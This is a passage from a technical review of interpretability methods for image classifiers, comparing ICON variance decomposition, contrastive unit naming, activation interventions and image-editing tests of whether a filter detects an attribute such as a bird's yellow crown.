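Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, start from a layer's activations instead of a class score. Their method, ICON, needs a few hundred images with attribute labels and the outcome that the network should predict, such as a diagnosis. It returns the share of the layer's variance that belongs to each attribute and to the outcome, and the share that none of them explains. It works as follows:

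1. Find a weighted mix of the attributes and outcome, and a weighted mix of the layer's units, that have the largest possible covariance. This technique is partial least squares.
2. Subtract from both sets what this pair accounts for, and repeat until a new pair adds less than 1%.
3. Within each pair, rank the attributes by their squared weights. Add them to a regression one at a time in this order, and credit each with the extra variance it explains in the mix of units.
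4. Scale these credits by how much of the layer's variance each mix of units carries, and add them up.

Step 3 assigns the first attribute all the variance that it shares with later ones. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine which attribute should get this variance, and call their rule "an explicit allocation convention". They chose it to avoid false alarms when checking whether a network relies on something it shouldn't.

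They tested ICON on simulated images for which they knew the true shares. Of 100 attributes, 15 affected the images, and 60 of the other 85 were correlated with an attribute that did. Error was measured from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). One layer before the output, ICON's median error over 90 networks was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 compared with ICON's 0.15.

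Linear probes and ICON differed most on attributes that occur with a cause but are not causes themselves. As the correlation between such an attribute and the cause rose from 0 to 0.6, the attribute's importance was multiplied by 8 to 12 under linear probes and by 1.0 to 1.2 under ICON.

This simulation suits ICON's convention of giving shared variance to the stronger attribute. The attributes that affect the images are independent of one another, so no two real causes explain the same variance. Any other attribute correlated with a real cause is a weaker copy of it, so giving the shared variance to the stronger one is correct.

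### Marks on skin photographs

Rane and colleagues also trained ten networks to diagnose skin lesions. They inserted the outline of a microscope lens into 0% to 90% of the training images of melanoma, a skin cancer, so that some networks learned to use it. As the percentage rose, the outline's share of the variance in output scores that ICON could explain rose from about 0% to 43%.

The more demanding test used the network trained on images without the outline. The researchers added the outline to a growing share of the melanoma test images, until its correlation with melanoma reached 0.94. ICON gave the outline less than 1% throughout the last two layers, while a linear probe gave it up to 12%. The probe's result shows that the outline can be read from the layer, but not that the network relies on it.

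The researchers assume that the outline's true importance in this network is zero because the network couldn't have learned to use it. But an unfamiliar black ring might still change the scores. The researchers added the ring themselves, so they could have checked this by comparing each image's scores with and without it.

The unexplained share is the most useful part of ICON's output for anyone naming units. With nine kinds of mark and nine diagnoses as candidates, it was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. At the output, it was about 55% for the network without the shortcut and 42% for one trained with the outline in 40% of melanoma images. A filter-attribute distribution would have divided 100% among the same candidates. The unexplained share doesn't distinguish between an attribute missing from the list and a listed attribute that the layer represents nonlinearly.

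In a study of brain scans, ICON's results suggested that a network trained to recognise binge drinkers had mostly learned to recognise a person's sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This supports the interpretation, although the drop was measured on a retrained network and so is only indirect evidence of what the original had learned.

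### When the strongest attribute takes the credit

Suppose that the attributes "yellow crown" and "yellow head" each have a variance of 1 and that their correlation is 0.9. One filter responds only to yellow crowns. A second filter responds to yellow crowns with a strength of 1 and to yellow heads with a strength of 0.9.

The mixed filter has a variance of 1 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 3.43. Its covariance with crowns is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, so crowns alone explain 1.81² = 3.28 of that variance, or 95.5%, and heads add only the remaining 4.5%. The table compares this rule with two others and with the weights from ordinary regression.

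| | Crown filter: crown, head | Mixed filter: crown, head |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attribute first, as in ICON | 100%, 0% | 95.5%, 4.5% |
| Average over both orders | 59.5%, 40.5% | 50.5%, 49.5% |
| Only what each attribute adds last | 19%, 0% | 5.5%, 4.5% |
| Regression weights | 1, 0 | 1, 0.9 |

ICON's rule describes the crown filter well but gives almost the same description of the mixed filter. Averaging over both orders works well for the mixed filter, but it attributes 40.5% of the crown filter to heads, which that filter does not respond to. Only the regression weights are right for both filters. They depend on the images that contain just one of the two attributes, so they require many such images and correct labels.

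The ranking can also easily change from one sample of images to another. If other influences account for half of the mixed filter's variance, heads would rank first in about 42% of samples of 250 images. In those samples, heads would get about 94% of the explained variance and crowns about 6%.

Including the outcome causes a related problem for birds. Rane and colleagues recommend including it so that an attribute doesn't get credit just for accompanying the right answer. But a good classifier's warbler score follows the label "Yellow Warbler" more closely than it follows any single attribute. ICON would therefore credit most of the score to the species and little to the yellow crown, even if the network recognised warblers by their crowns. This may be acceptable to someone looking for an improper shortcut, but it would hide how the network recognises warblers.

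### Comparing images that look alike

Contrastive Semantic Projection, the naming method of Bouanani and colleagues, looks for images that show the distracting attribute without the one that activates the unit. It takes the 30 images that most activate a unit. For each, it finds the most similar image, according to CLIP, whose activation is below the unit's average. It then removes from the first image's vector the part that points in the direction of the second:

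v = p − γ (p · q) q,

where p and q are CLIP's vectors for the activating and the contrasting image, both of length one, and γ sets the strength of the subtraction. After adding up the results for all 30 pairs, with more weight on stronger activations, the method chooses the phrase whose vector fits best.

Suppose a unit detects spider webs, and its top images show spiders on webs. If we simplify by giving spiders and webs separate directions, such an image might have the vector 0.8 × spider + 0.6 × web, so "spider" fits it best. A contrasting image of a spider without a web has a vector only in the spider direction, so the subtraction with γ = 1 leaves 0.6 × web. The method made this correction on the real spider-web unit mentioned earlier.

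On 200 filters of a ResNet-50, images generated from the method's labels reached an average of 34.4% of each filter's highest activation, compared with 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect and 28.2% for a similar method without contrasting images. On a ResNet-101, the method beat CLIP-Dissect by only one percentage point. The labels' correlation with activations on real photographs hardly improved, and it was higher for a method that fits labels to the whole range of activations.

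The subtraction can also remove the right attribute. For a unit that detects elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in similar surroundings. Subtracting them removed much of the animal attribute, and the label became "elephant tree", a kind of plant. Halving γ restored "African elephant". On skin lesions, where the paired images had an average similarity of 0.96, the full subtraction left little information for choosing a label. With diagnoses as the only candidate labels, the correlation between labels and activations was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect.

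For birds, the method needs a photograph that has the distracting attribute but not the true one. If every bird with a yellow head also has a yellow crown, the most similar bird that doesn't activate a filter for yellow crowns will have neither. The subtraction may then rule out the shape of the bird or the branch it sits on, but "yellow head" and "yellow crown" will both remain possible labels for the filter.

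### Intervening on activations

Suppose that two filters are always active together, each at a level of 2.0. The first has a weight of 0 in the warbler score and the second a weight of 1.5. In observed photographs, the warbler score is 3.0 higher whenever either filter is active, so both look equally important. Setting only the first filter to zero leaves the score unchanged, while setting only the second to zero lowers it by 3.0. Intervening can separate the two filters because it creates a combination of activations that no photograph produced.

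In the last layer, we can read these effects directly from the weights. For earlier layers, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, fit a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its causes. Their method has four steps:

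1. At several layers, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the activations into a smaller set of maps and then reconstructs them. The training favours maps that are smooth and mostly inactive, and penalises changes to the classifier's output.
2. Run many images through the classifier and set each compressed map to zero at random, with a probability of 0.1. Record how the later maps and the output change.
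3. Average each map over the image and sort the results into two levels, roughly "low" and "high".
4. Fit the Bayesian network to these records, with each layer's variables depending on those of the layer before.

The effect of setting a variable X to the value x on an outcome y is

P(y | do(X = x)) − P(y),

where "do" means that we set the value ourselves instead of observing it. Harradon and colleagues average this over the values that X takes. They work with compressed maps because changing one raw activation could create a pattern that no image would ever produce.

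For a network that recognises pedestrians, the largest average effect of any variable was 0.175. A map that seemed to follow the outline of a person had an effect of 0.097, and one that seemed to detect feet had an effect of 0.0007. The researchers also applied the method to a bird classifier and found maps that seemed to detect heads and body colour, but they don't report effects for these.

Anyone who can zero a map can measure effects like these directly by rerunning the classifier, without building a Bayesian network or reducing each map to two levels. The network's advantage is that one can query it about many combinations without running the classifier each time.

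More importantly, the variables have no names, so Harradon and colleagues interpreted each map by looking at the images with the most similar maps. Their label "feet" could therefore be wrong in the same way as any label based on top images. Intervening on a unit shows how it affects the decision, but we have to change the attribute to find out whether it activates the unit.

*Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) defines an attribute as necessary for a class if every image that the network assigns to the class has the attribute, and as sufficient if every image with the attribute is assigned to that class. These definitions are useful, but despite the paper's title, they describe observed images and don't involve changing an attribute to test its effect. If yellow crowns and black throats always occur together, both will be equally necessary and sufficient.

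### Editing one attribute in the image

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define an attribute's effect as

E[f(image) | do(attribute = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(attribute = 0)],

where f is the classifier's output and E is the average over images. We would add the attribute to every picture, remove it from every picture, and compare the average outputs.

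The researchers first tested this on images they could control completely. In one set, a classifier had to tell horizontal from vertical bars, which could be red or green. In another, a classifier had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the researchers pasted an object into some pictures. The table compares the true effect of the colour or object with two measures that involve no editing: the difference in average output between images with and without the attribute, and TCAV.

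| | Share of each class with the attribute | True effect | Difference in average output | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the classifier does not use colour. Its average outputs for red and green bars differ by 0.21 only because 60% of red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of green ones. Both measures that don't involve editing overstate the effect in every row.

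Changing one attribute in a real photograph requires an image-editing program, which can also confuse the attributes. Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator on the classifier's own training data and warn that it may add cars when it is meant to add bicycles. For bars with shares of 99% and 50%, the true effect of colour was 0.39. Generating both versions of each image from scratch gave an estimate of 0.44, but changing the colour of existing images gave only 0.04. We would need the second method to explain the classifier's decision on a particular photograph.

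A generator trained on many other pictures has a better chance of separating these attributes. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) made 38,400 images of birds from CUB-200-2011 species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. When they prompted a text-to-image model for this bird, it produced an ordinary Blue Jay, so they generated two images in parallel, one of the Blue Jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. The two started from the same random noise and shared much of each early step, then gradually became independent. They kept only the Blue Jay image.

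The researchers generated 500 images for each pairing of a species and an attribute and kept the 50 in which a vision-language model detected the new attribute with the highest confidence. People then checked samples and removed unreliable attributes and pairings. The final set covers 33 species and 32 attributes.

Bader and colleagues used these images to test concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict an image's attributes and then use them to predict the class. The models could not reliably recognise the replaced attributes. For the Blue Jay with a yellow crown, one model predicted the species' usual blue crown. Several leading vision-language models also failed. Naming methods that take attribute scores from CLIP may therefore be unreliable, because such a model may recognise the species and then report its usual attributes.

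The same images could test whether a filter is named correctly. A filter that detects yellow crowns should respond more to the edited Blue Jays than to ordinary ones from the same generator. Both sets need to come from the same generator because the filter might otherwise respond to artifacts of the generator instead of the crowns.

An edit is useful for this purpose only if it leaves the other attributes unchanged. *CASL* (2026) proposes a measure that compares the change in the intended attribute with changes in others, using a classifier for each. But classifiers trained on photographs in which two attributes always occur together can't distinguish which of the two an edit changed, so a person would have to check. Some editing programs, such as *Causal-Adapter* (2025), are designed to update every attribute that depends on the edited one. This is appropriate for showing how a bird would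 look if it were female, but not for testing whether a filter responds to its crown.

Some attributes can't change separately. A completely yellow head includes a yellow crown, so no edit can change the crown's colour and leave the head completely yellow. The most we can do is compare a yellow crown on an otherwise grey head with a grey crown on an otherwise yellow head.

### Two attributes that never occur apart

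Suppose that 200 of 1,000 photographs show birds with both a yellow crown and a black throat, and the other 800 show neither. A filter has an activation of 10 on the 200 and 1 on the rest. In fact it responds only to the crown. Here is what each remedy would tell us if we applied it to this filter:

| Remedy | Result | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Any two weights that add up to 9 | Nothing in the data |
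| U-ACE's regression, with equal attribute scores | About 4.5 for each attribute | The prior |
| ICON | All the explained variance for one attribute | The order of the labels in the file |
| Contrasting images | Both names remain | No photograph shows one attribute alone |
| Switching off the filter | The filter's effect on each species' score | The class weights |
| Editing the photographs | 10 with only the crown, 1 with only the throat | The filter's response |

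Only the edited photographs provide evidence that the filter detects the yellow crown rather than the black throat. Suppose a crown detector fires with probability 0.8 when a photograph shows a yellow crown and 0.1 otherwise, and a throat detector does the same for black throats. The original photographs then give zero weight of evidence for one name over the other, because the two attributes occur together. If the filter fires on a single edited photograph with a yellow crown and no black throat, the odds in favour of "yellow crown" increase by a factor of eight.

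We should edit both attributes, because the filter might not detect either one by itself. The original photographs are consistent with at least four rules, which differ only on the edited ones:

| | Both | Crown only | Throat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the crown | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Detects the throat | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Needs both | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Responds to either | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

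If we recoloured only the crown and the activation fell to 1, the filter could be responding to the crown alone or only to both attributes together. We could then find out which by recolouring only the throat.

Editing the image could also lower the activation, for example by blurring the feathers. To check for this, we can repaint the crown in its original yellow. If the activation falls as much as it did with the new colour, the edit has damaged something other than the colour, and we need a better editing program before we can link the filter to an attribute.
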